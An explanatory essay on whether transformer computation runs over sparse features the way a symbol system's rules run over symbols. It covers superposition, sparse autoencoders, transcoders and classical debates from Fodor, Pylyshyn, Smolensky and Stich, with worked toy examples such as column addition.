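# Whether transformer computation runs over sparse features as a symbol system's rules run over symbols

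## Transformers, sparse features and symbol systems

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores each word or word fragment in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. Most such models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers that compute mainly by matrix multiplication. Engineers can print out every number in a trained transformer and still not see how it arrives at an answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out. Much of its recent work looks for sparse features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors. Each feature is active on few inputs, and people can often label it with an ordinary concept such as "Texas" or "text in Arabic script".

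Researchers now diagram a model's processing as a chain of steps between features, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" helps to activate "say Austin". These diagrams resemble a much older account of thinking, in which rules turn symbols into other symbols, as in a proof or a computer program. Stating the question of whether the model's computation also works this way requires some background on both neural networks and symbol systems.

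### One token through a transformer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Before the network runs, a program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The token to follow is the last, "is", because the model predicts the next word at its position.

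A lookup table first replaces the token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is the same wherever "is" occurs. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply a sum:

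$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{layers } l} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $a_l$ is what the attention part of layer $l$ adds and $m_l$ is what its MLP adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the position of "is", a head compares a vector computed there with vectors computed at "Dallas", "state" and all the other positions up to that point, and turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

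$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight for taking from $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Nothing about Dallas can reach the position of "is" by any other route. With the weights held fixed the formula is linear, so doubling the vector at "Dallas" doubles what arrives from there. The nonlinear part of attention lies in computing the weights. (Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it, a step called normalization, and exact linearity requires holding that fixed too.)

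The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works only on the vector at "is". It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then passes each number through a nonlinear function and multiplies the resulting list by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A simple nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

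After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. "Austin" has the highest probability, so the program appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next word.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Only a few neurons each stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can't tell from this neuron's activity alone which of the four unrelated things is in the text, and describing the model's processing in terms of thousands of neurons like it would explain very little.

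The usual explanation starts from the idea that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that a vector holding several concepts is the sum of their vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with two numbers per vector, in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. A plane has only two directions at right angles to each other, so it can hold only two concepts without overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Storing more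 features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. In the simplest case, a single number stores two features, with positive values for feature A and negative values for feature B. A ReLU recovers A, and a ReLU applied after flipping the sign recovers B. This scheme fails only when both features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more features, because they contain a great many directions that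 are nearly at right angles to one another.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that features can be at right angles to one another and still each spread over many neurons, if the whole set is rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise, using a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalize from them to real networks.

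### Rewriting a vector as a few features

If a model does store many rarely active features in overlapping directions, one can try to get them back. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes an activation for each feature and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

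$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $e_i$ determines when feature $i$ is active, $d_i$ is the direction it contributes, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. People label a feature only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

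Suppose the vectors have two numbers each and the dictionary has three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: "Texas" at (1, 0), "Korean text" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "citation" at (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same three directions, with all constants zero. The vector (2, 0) has dot products 2, −1 and −1 with them. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving "Texas" at 2, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. Now let "Texas" and "Korean text" both be present at strength 1. The vector is (0.5, 0.87), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder rebuilds about (0.25, 0.43). The encoder picks the right two features but at half their strength, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original. With directions this crowded, the method depends on features rarely occurring together.

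Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

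Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which its activation was high. No single neuron matched the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated with the Arabic feature's at 0.91.

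None of this shows that the model uses the feature. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate copying and sparsity, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. To test this, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero while the model ran, and its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. That is good evidence that the model uses this one feature, which they chose partly because it was easy to test. Caution is warranted for autoencoder features generally. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though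 they took the match between the two transformers as a sign that features have some existence beyond one model.

### A small symbol system

Column addition, as children learn it, is a small but complete symbol system. The tokens are digits written in rows and columns, plus a carry mark that is 0 or 1. The rules are a table with 200 entries, one for each combination of top digit, bottom digit and carry. Each entry gives a digit to write below the line and a carry to put above the next column. The program starts at the right with a carry of 0, looks up the column, writes what the table gives, moves one column left and repeats. After the last column, it writes down the final carry if it is 1. For 47 + 38, the entry for (7, 8, 0) gives 5 with a carry of 1, and the entry for (4, 3, 1) gives 8 with a carry of 0, so the answer is 85.

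Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, summarizes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classical definition of a physical symbol system. In this definition, symbols are distinct physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes create, modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. Expressions can designate things, as the numeral "47" designates a number.

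The program matches the shape "7" against the shapes in its table, without using the number that the shape stands for. It would run just as well if a star replaced every 7 in the sums and in the table. In this sense, the rules respond to form. The color of the ink doesn't affect the answer, but erasing the carry mark before the second column is added changes 85 to 75. The same table serves every column, so the entry for (7, 8, 0) works in the thousands column just as it does in the units column.

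### Rules, or something underneath them

In the late 1980s cognitive scientists argued over whether the mind is a symbol system. The classicists, among them Newell, Simon, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that cognition is rule-governed processing of symbols. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts that the pair's 1988 critique of neural networks rested on two properties of symbol systems: compositional representations and structure-sensitive operations. A system that represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as a relation with three slots can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from its form alone. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) opposed the classicists, arguing that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, that each unit takes part in many such patterns, and that the exact laws govern the units. He held that a description in terms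 of concepts and rules can be useful, but will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. He therefore rejected the compromise view that a network merely implements a symbolic program that is exact and complete at its own level.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the challenge has not been met. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues report that replacing the internal vectors of several networks, including large language models, with vectors built by an explicit symbolic formula left the networks' behavior largely the same. The formula accounts for how the vectors encode structure, but the network's own weights still carry out all later processing of those vectors.

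Sparse features make the old disagreement more precise. A feature is a pattern over many neurons, much like a concept in Smolensky's account, and superposition is close to his claim that each unit takes part in many patterns. He would be wrong about transformers if their exact laws could be stated in terms of features alone, but right if features described the computation only approximately and what they left out still affected later steps, even if the features were easy to interpret.

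A sparse autoencoder cannot settle whether a transformer has rules that run over its features, because it describes one vector at a time. It supplies a vocabulary of readable features, but a symbol system also needs operations that run over its vocabulary. A readable feature may not take part in the computation, as a window on an adding machine can display the current carry accurately although covering it changes no sum. Removing the Arabic-script feature does alter the output, but that does not show that a rule takes one feature to another. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in these models, and they add that identifying the units is not enough without knowing how they interact. They look for the interactions with transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through features.

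## What it takes for a process to run over symbols

In a diagram of a model's processing, an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" may represent a rule that takes the first feature to the second. It may also connect two features whose activations rise and fall together only because both depend on something missing from the diagram. Classical theorists of the mind had to explain how these cases differ for symbols, and their texts provide most of a standard for features.

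### Processes that respond to form

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines a physical symbol system using the notions of designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. In *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980), Newell made designation relative to a process: X designates Y for a process if the process's behavior depends on Y when it takes X as input. So a pattern that no process takes as input designates nothing, even if an observer can read it.

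Newell and Simon added five further requirements:

- Any symbol can designate any expression.
- Some expression designates each process the machine can perform.
- The machine has processes for creating any expression and for modifying it in arbitrary ways.
- An expression, once created, lasts until something explicitly modifies or deletes it.
- The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

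A system that meets all five requirements is a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any machine can. Many machines run rules over symbols without being universal, so a transformer doesn't have to be universal for its steps to run over features. But the requirement that expressions last matters here, because it means only the system's own processes change its symbols.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) sets two conditions for a Classical system, compositional representations and structure-sensitive operations. Its example of such an operation is a rule that takes any expression of the form P&Q and writes P. The same rule derives "A" from "A&B" and "(A∨B∨C)" from "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)". Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this as a claim about physical causes. The physical properties that encode the symbols' structure must be "the very properties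 that cause the system to behave as it does", so a machine that stores expressions but runs without depending on their structure doesn't qualify.

They illustrated this with two simple machines. One writes the corresponding P whenever a token of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The other is a network in which a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". Both get from A&B to A. Erasing the labels doesn't change the network's behavior, because they exist only in the researchers' diagram, but changing the expression on the tape changes what the tape machine does. Even replacing an expression with a synonym can alter the computation, since the rules match shapes and not meanings. Rosenbloom makes the same point about a small network that maps one word to another. A separate encoder turns the word into a vector, and the network processes only the vector, so the word itself has no effect on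 the processing.

Researchers also choose feature labels such as "Texas", and the open question is about the activations those labels describe. Fodor and Pylyshyn would object that a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" looks just like their network of labeled nodes, because an activation has no parts for a rule to match. Such a chain is indeed not a full Classical system. But they also distinguish theories that posit symbols from theories that posit symbol systems, and only symbol systems have sentence-like structure. Features could be symbols without forming a symbol system, and a feature's form would then be which feature it is and how strongly it is active. Whether features combine into larger structures is a further question that arises only if the processing runs over features.

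A transformer could run rules over symbols even if nobody can find the rules written down inside it. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a Classical machine needs explicit symbols but not explicit rules, and that engineers can wire in the whole program if the machine never has to examine or modify it. Some rules must be wired in, because a computer that had every rule written down and none wired in would never take a step. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but wants the rule for drawing the conclusion written down as another premise. Once Achilles has written it down, he needs a further rule to apply that one, and so on without end. In a transformer, the learned weights could be the wired-in rules.

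### Readable and operative

Two machines add pairs of two-digit numbers, starting with the units. Each has a cell, C, which its units stage sets to 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more and to 0 otherwise. In machine A, the tens stage reads C and adds an extra 1 if C is 1. In machine B, the tens stage compares the units digit of the answer with the units digit of the top number and adds an extra 1 if the answer's digit is smaller, without reading C. This always works. For example, adding a digit to 7 either gives 7, 8 or 9, or gives ten or more and leaves a units digit below 7.

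Both machines output 85 for 47 + 38, and they agree on every other sum. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder, a small program that predicts the carry from the state of C. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, and the decoder predicts correctly for all 100 pairs in both machines. A more powerful decoder or a larger sample would not distinguish the machines, because the decoder's score depends only on how often each state of C occurs with each true carry, and those frequencies are the same in A and B.

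A researcher can distinguish the two machines by intervening. If she sets C to 0 during 47 + 38, just before the tens stage runs, machine A prints 75 and machine B still prints 85. If she instead leaves C alone and changes the written units digit from 5 to 9, machine A prints 89, while machine B compares 9 with 7, finds no carry and prints 79.

An observer can read the carry from C in both machines, but only machine A's rules use it. Machine B is just as much a symbol system, because its rules run over digits, but an observer who took C for one of its symbols would be mistaken. A sparse dictionary could lead to the same mistake by identifying features that can be read from a transformer's activations but that its computation doesn't use.

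An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that changes the answer. A third machine might add the extra 1 if either C is 1 or the comparison shows that a carry is needed. Setting C to 0 during 47 + 38 would then have no effect, but setting C to 1 during 42 + 35 would turn 77 into 87.

### Can part of a vector be a cause?

Machine A stores the carry in its own cell, but a sparse feature is a direction, and the model stores only the sum of the active directions. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that the components of such a sum cannot cause anything. They were criticizing the coding scheme in Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in which each unit computes the product of a feature of a variable and a feature of its value.

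Let "John" be the vector (1, 2) and "Mary" be (2, −1), and let the roles of agent and patient be (1, 1) and (1, −1). To pair a name with a role, multiply each number in the name by each number in the role. To represent John as the agent and Mary as the patient, add the two results:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

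Four units now hold 3, −1, 1 and 3. No unit or pair of units holds John's (1, 2), but adding the two columns and halving recovers it. Subtracting the second column from the first and halving gives Mary's (2, −1).

Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes and reconstructs Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. Applied to this example, it runs as follows:

1. A Classical constituent is tokened, meaning that it is actually present, whenever the expression that contains it is.
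2. A process is sensitive to a constituent only if the constituent helps to cause what the process does.
3. Something that is not tokened cannot cause anything.
4. When the four units hold 3, −1, 1 and 3, neither "John" nor "Mary" is tokened.
5. So neither can cause what the network does next, and no process in the network is sensitive to them.

If the argument is right, it also applies to sparse features, because the "Texas" feature is one term in a sum and the residual stream contains only the total.

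The weak point is the notion of tokening. If a constituent is tokened only when it has a place of its own, then it seems false that untokened things cannot be causes. If a fifth unit is connected to the two units in the top row, with a weight of one half on each, its activity is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the first number in "John". If another name takes over the agent role, the fifth unit will hold the first number of that name, and changing the patient will not affect it. If instead a constituent is tokened when some physical property of the system encodes it and affects what happens next, then the four units do token "John". Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves seem committed to something like this looser notion, since they point out that an ordinary computer may scatter the tokens of adjacent symbols across its memory.

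Aydede objects that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for the crucial claim, beyond asking how else a process could respond to structure. He thinks nobody yet knows whether processes can respond to constituents that are only implicit in a vector, though he notes David Chalmers's claim to have built a network that does this. Aydede argues that if such networks are possible, they meet both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions. How they meet them is a matter of implementation, so the networks are not rivals to the Classical view. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses Smolensky's scheme to argue instead that networks can account for systematic patterns of representation without implementing a Classical architecture.

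Smolensky was willing to give up the claim that symbols cause a system's behavior. In his 1988 account, units take part in numerical computation, and what looks like a single symbolic operation, such as fetching an item from memory, results from many smaller numerical ones. By 1995 he was arguing that symbolic structure can explain a network's behavior without appearing in the step-by-step algorithm that produces that behavior.

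The four units show how this could happen. Flipping the signs in the second column changes 3, −1, 1, 3 into 3, 1, 1, −3, which is the code for Mary as the agent and John as the patient. The same two sign changes exchange the roles of any other pair of names. "Exchange agent and patient" therefore describes exactly what the network computes, and it explains why the answer is right for any names. But the procedure itself consists of two sign changes and never retrieves "John".

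Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarizes Smolensky's view as the claim that mental representations are vectors that encode Classical trees, the branching structures that show how an expression is built up. His rejection of this view is understandable, because if the structure has no causal role, it seems a coincidence that the numerical steps always respect it. In the toy network, multiplying names by roles guarantees that they do. The structure may also have a causal role there, since replacing "John" with another name changes the output exactly as the rule prescribes, and once the names and roles are fixed, no other fact about the units affects the output.

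It seems best to side with Aydede and count the toy network as running a process over symbols. Experiments on a real model can show whether later states depend on a direction, but not whether the direction is present in some stricter sense that makes no difference to any of these dependences.

### Planets or caloric

Smolensky expected most networks to be less tidy than this one. He thought they satisfy many soft constraints at once, so their performance usually departs somewhat from any hard rule. If a symbolic description is only roughly right, it is still unclear what to say about the symbols.

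Stich (1988), in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, compared such symbols to caloric, the weightless fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat. Caloric theory was productive for a long time, and Sadi Carnot still used it in the work that led to the second law of thermodynamics. But the kinetic theory, which explains heat as molecular motion, predicted more phenomena more accurately, and scientists concluded that caloric didn't exist. Stich argued that if the exact laws of cognition hold only below the level of symbols, then symbolic theories are false and their symbols probably don't exist.

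A false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that there were no planets. Stich thinks that whether a rejected theory's entities exist depends on whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with them, and he admits that this is a judgment call. He thought that networks contained nothing we could identify with symbols. In a symbolic model, ceasing to believe that the hippie touched the debutante means adding a negation sign to a stored expression. Retraining a network adjusts weights throughout it, and usually no stable group of units represents the sentence both before and after.

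Two years later Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon argued that if beliefs are real, a network would need to contain states that are functionally discrete, have a meaning we can state, and play a causal role in producing behavior and other beliefs. They illustrated discreteness with Alice, who wants to go to her office both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant. Common sense allows that only one of these reasons may have caused her to go, although she had both. The two adding machines differ in the same way, since machine B contains two usable signals of the carry but its tens stage responds to only one of them.

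Sparse features weaken Stich's case, at least for a network's temporary states. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues removed was fairly discrete, interpretable and causally active. But Stich's examples concern stored beliefs, which in a network are in the weights. An experiment on activations does not show that anything in the weights is equally discrete. It also does not show that the laws of the network's behavior can be stated in terms of features, and his argument depends mainly on those laws.

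### Three conditions

These texts suggest three conditions that a process must meet to run over symbols. No single text lists all three, and another reader might divide the conditions differently.

The causation condition requires that later states change because the symbol token changed, not because of something correlated with it. It is based on two earlier requirements: Fodor and Pylyshyn's that the properties encoding the symbols be the ones that cause the behavior, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon's that there be discrete states with causal roles. Machine A meets the condition for the carry in C, but Machine B does not.

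The closure condition is that earlier symbols and the rules fix the later symbols, with nothing outside that vocabulary making a difference. Write $x$ for the complete physical state of the machine, $S(x)$ for the symbols it contains and $F(x)$ for the state one step later. Closure holds if, for any two states,

$$S(x) = S(x') \;\Rightarrow\; S(F(x)) = S(F(x'))$$

If a process runs over symbols, two states with the same symbols must still match each other in their symbols after one step, however else they differ. This condition rests on Newell and Simon's picture of processes that make expressions out of expressions, and on their requirement that expressions last until something explicitly changes them. Smolensky and the classicists disagreed most directly about this condition.

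The generality condition requires the same operation to apply wherever a token of the right form occurs. It comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of a process that operates on any representation with a given structure, however simple or complex. The column-addition program meets the condition by using the same table for every column. A machine with a separate table for each column could give all the same answers without meeting it. A misprint in one of those tables would then affect only that column.

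A system can meet one condition and fail another. In machine B, the digits and C together determine the next symbols on every ordinary run, so a vocabulary that includes C satisfies closure even though C causes nothing. An adding machine that reads its carry but adds a stray 1 whenever one of its parts gets hot meets the causation condition for the carry but fails closure. All three conditions apply to the system itself, while mechanistic faithfulness, the requirement that a simplified replacement use the original model's own mechanism, applies to the evidence about the system.

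### A calculator and a network that reads aloud

A simple pocket calculator easily meets the conditions. It might store each decimal digit as four bits and add column by column through a single circuit. During 47 + 38, changing the stored 7 (0111) to a 5 (0101) changes the answer from 85 to 83, so the stored digit is a cause of the answer. The answer depends on the digits and the operation, not on the display's brightness or the time between key presses, so closure holds. The circuit treats every column alike, so the operation is general. The calculator is still not a physical symbol system under Newell and Simon's full definition, because it can hold only a few numbers and has no expressions for most of its own processes.

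NETtalk is a harder case. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained this network in the 1980s to pronounce English text. It received seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, with 80 hidden units in between. To see what the hidden units had learned, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the units' activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound and grouped the averages by similarity. The vowels fell into one large cluster and the consonants into another, with smaller groups of similar sounds inside each. Networks with different random starting weights formed much the same clusters.

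The clusters are readable, but the case that NETtalk computes with them is weak. No stage of the network computes which cluster a vector belongs to, and the output units just receive 80 numbers. An experimenter could test for causation by pushing the hidden units along the direction from the average consonant to the average vowel and listening for a systematic change in the sounds. Grouping the averages doesn't test this, and neither does finding the same clusters in different networks, since many machines could be built with the same idle cell C.

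Closure fails for the label "vowel" because the network has to pronounce the "a" in "cat" and the "a" in "cake" differently, though both are vowels. The finest labels, such as "a as in cat", do determine the sound, but only because Sejnowski and Rosenberg sorted the activations by sound before averaging them, so the labels already include the sound. Generality would require an operation that treats all vowels alike, and similarity between the averages doesn't show that such an operation exists.

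### Rules with exceptions

Closure may seem too strict a requirement, because if it allows no exceptions, even a calculator with a failing battery violates it, and so would any brain. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor argued that the laws of every science except basic physics have exceptions. Money can be coins, paper or ledger entries, so an economic law about money holds only because many different physical processes happen to produce the economic result. When one of them occasionally doesn't, only a lower-level science can explain the exception. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same idea to behavior, which they describe as the joint effect of symbol manipulation and other causes. Newell and Simon compare their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains important even though many diseases aren't caused by germs.

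The objection is right about closure without exceptions, but it does not follow that every exception is harmless. The classicists mostly had in mind breakdowns, such as a flat battery, and outside interference. Smolensky claimed that the symbols leave something out even when the network is working normally, and an exception of that kind threatens the symbolic account much more.

Enlarging the vocabulary can reduce the exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that continuous quantities may decide which rule applies, as in expert systems that weigh probabilities. Rosenbloom goes further and defines hybrid symbols, which have numbers attached. A feature with an activation strength fits his definition well. This extension seems fair, but it needs a limit. In Rosenbloom's scheme, every node of an ordinary neural network is also a hybrid symbol, and a vocabulary that includes every neuron's exact activation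 satisfies closure trivially. Closure is informative only if somebody chose the vocabulary for other reasons, as researchers choose sparse features because they are few and readable.

The most useful test of such a vocabulary is to swap what its symbols leave out between two runs. Swapping the batteries of two calculators changes no sums, because a working battery carries no information about the numbers. In a network, the test replaces the part of a vector that the features fail to capture with the corresponding part from a different prompt. If the later features and the output stay the same, the leftover part was like the battery, and closure holds well enough for a higher-level science. If they change in ways that depend on which prompt the replacement came from, the leftover part was carrying information that the computation used, and the rules over features are missing some of their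 inputs.

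## How transcoders and attribution graphs turn processing into steps between features

We have to write down the rules over features before we can check whether they are missing any inputs. In column addition, the rule was the table of 200 entries. For a transformer, we would at least want to know how much "Texas" at one layer adds to "say Austin" at a later one. Sparse autoencoders can find features on both sides of an MLP, but they don't give us this number, because the earlier features affect the later ones through the MLP's neurons.

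### Why autoencoder features don't connect

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses an example to explain how little an experiment on one input can establish. Suppose an autoencoder feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know how it affects a feature after the MLP. The experiment may show that the later feature depends on the surname feature in that sentence. But English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and on other inputs the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later one stays off.

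An autoencoder feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For example, suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is the activation of "Polish surname" and q is the activation of "inside parentheses". Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 if q is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if q is 1. So no single number describes the effect of p on this neuron, and a real MLP has thousands of neurons.

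The same problem appears in the standard formula for how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one. Write $z$ for the earlier activation, $z'$ for the later one and $y$ for the MLP's output. The usual estimate multiplies the earlier activation by a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the whole input. The estimate for one prompt applies only to that prompt. Researchers can average it over many prompts, but the average doesn't measure how much the connection matters on any one of them.

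### A network that does the MLP's job

A transcoder avoids the neurons by learning to predict the MLP's output directly from its input $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the average, over a large amount of text, of

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

while the language model itself stays fixed. These are almost the equations of a sparse autoencoder. The important difference is the target, which is now the MLP's output and no longer the input $x$. As with autoencoders, there are far more features than numbers in the vector. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, worked with transcoders that have 163,840 features for each layer of Qwen-3, a family of open models.

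In a transcoder, a feature's vector $e_i$ reads the MLP's input and its vector $d_i$ adds to the MLP's output. A single feature could respond to "Dallas" and add the direction for "Texas", which would be a small step of processing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) likewise describes transcoders as decomposing computations, whereas autoencoders decompose representations.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of a small research model, and tried to interpret each feature without knowing which of the two it came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and could not interpret one. For the autoencoder, they found a clear pattern for 38 features and could not interpret four. The samples are too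 small for the difference to mean much.

### A fixed weight and a changing activation

Consider a transcoder feature $i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer, both at the same token position. The residual stream that reaches $j$ is a sum, and one of its terms is $f_i(x)\,d_i$. Feature $j$ takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector $e_j$. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the part that $i$ contributes directly to $j$ is

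$$\underbrace{f_i(x)}_{\text{changes with the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

(Normalization multiplies the result by a further number that depends on the input.)

This split is Dunefsky and colleagues' main idea. The fixed factor depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text. The weights from all earlier features into $j$ show which of them can raise $j$ directly through the stream, so researchers can answer the question about surnames by checking whether an English-surname feature has a large positive weight into $j$.

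We can apply the same calculation to the words of the prompt by replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early open model with 12 layers, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, many of them Polish.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a person can learn from these weights by trying to work out what features respond to without looking at any text. In one of these blind studies, they picked a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and traced its inputs at one token. The main contributors at that token were features for semicolons. Attention added contributions from a feature for years at the previous token, one for surnames a little earlier, and one for an opening parenthesis earlier still. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons inside citations. When they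 then looked at the text, the feature's strongest examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They used activations from particular inputs as well as the fixed weights, and a handful of case studies is not a systematic test, as they acknowledge, but a guess this specific would be hard to get right by luck.

A contribution that comes through attention has one more factor. If feature $i$ is at position $k$ and feature $j$ is at position $m$, then a head that connects them carries

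$$A_{mk} \times f_i(x) \times (e_j \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i)$$

The last factor is again fixed, but the model computes the attention weight $A_{mk}$ anew for each prompt. The weight between two features at different positions is therefore constant only if the attention weight is.

The MLP's nonlinearity remains, because every transcoder feature still applies a ReLU to its total input, but the influences of earlier features now add up before the ReLU is applied. This is a much better candidate for a rule than anything autoencoders provide. But the steps are this simple partly because Dunefsky and colleagues chose a network in which features cannot interact in any other way, so this simplicity alone is not evidence about how the MLP works.

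### Features that write to many layers

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer's MLP output. They tend to produce long chains of near-duplicate features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. One likely cause is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer in many models. Normalization then shrinks older information relative to newer information, so later layers have to add the older information again to keep it usable.

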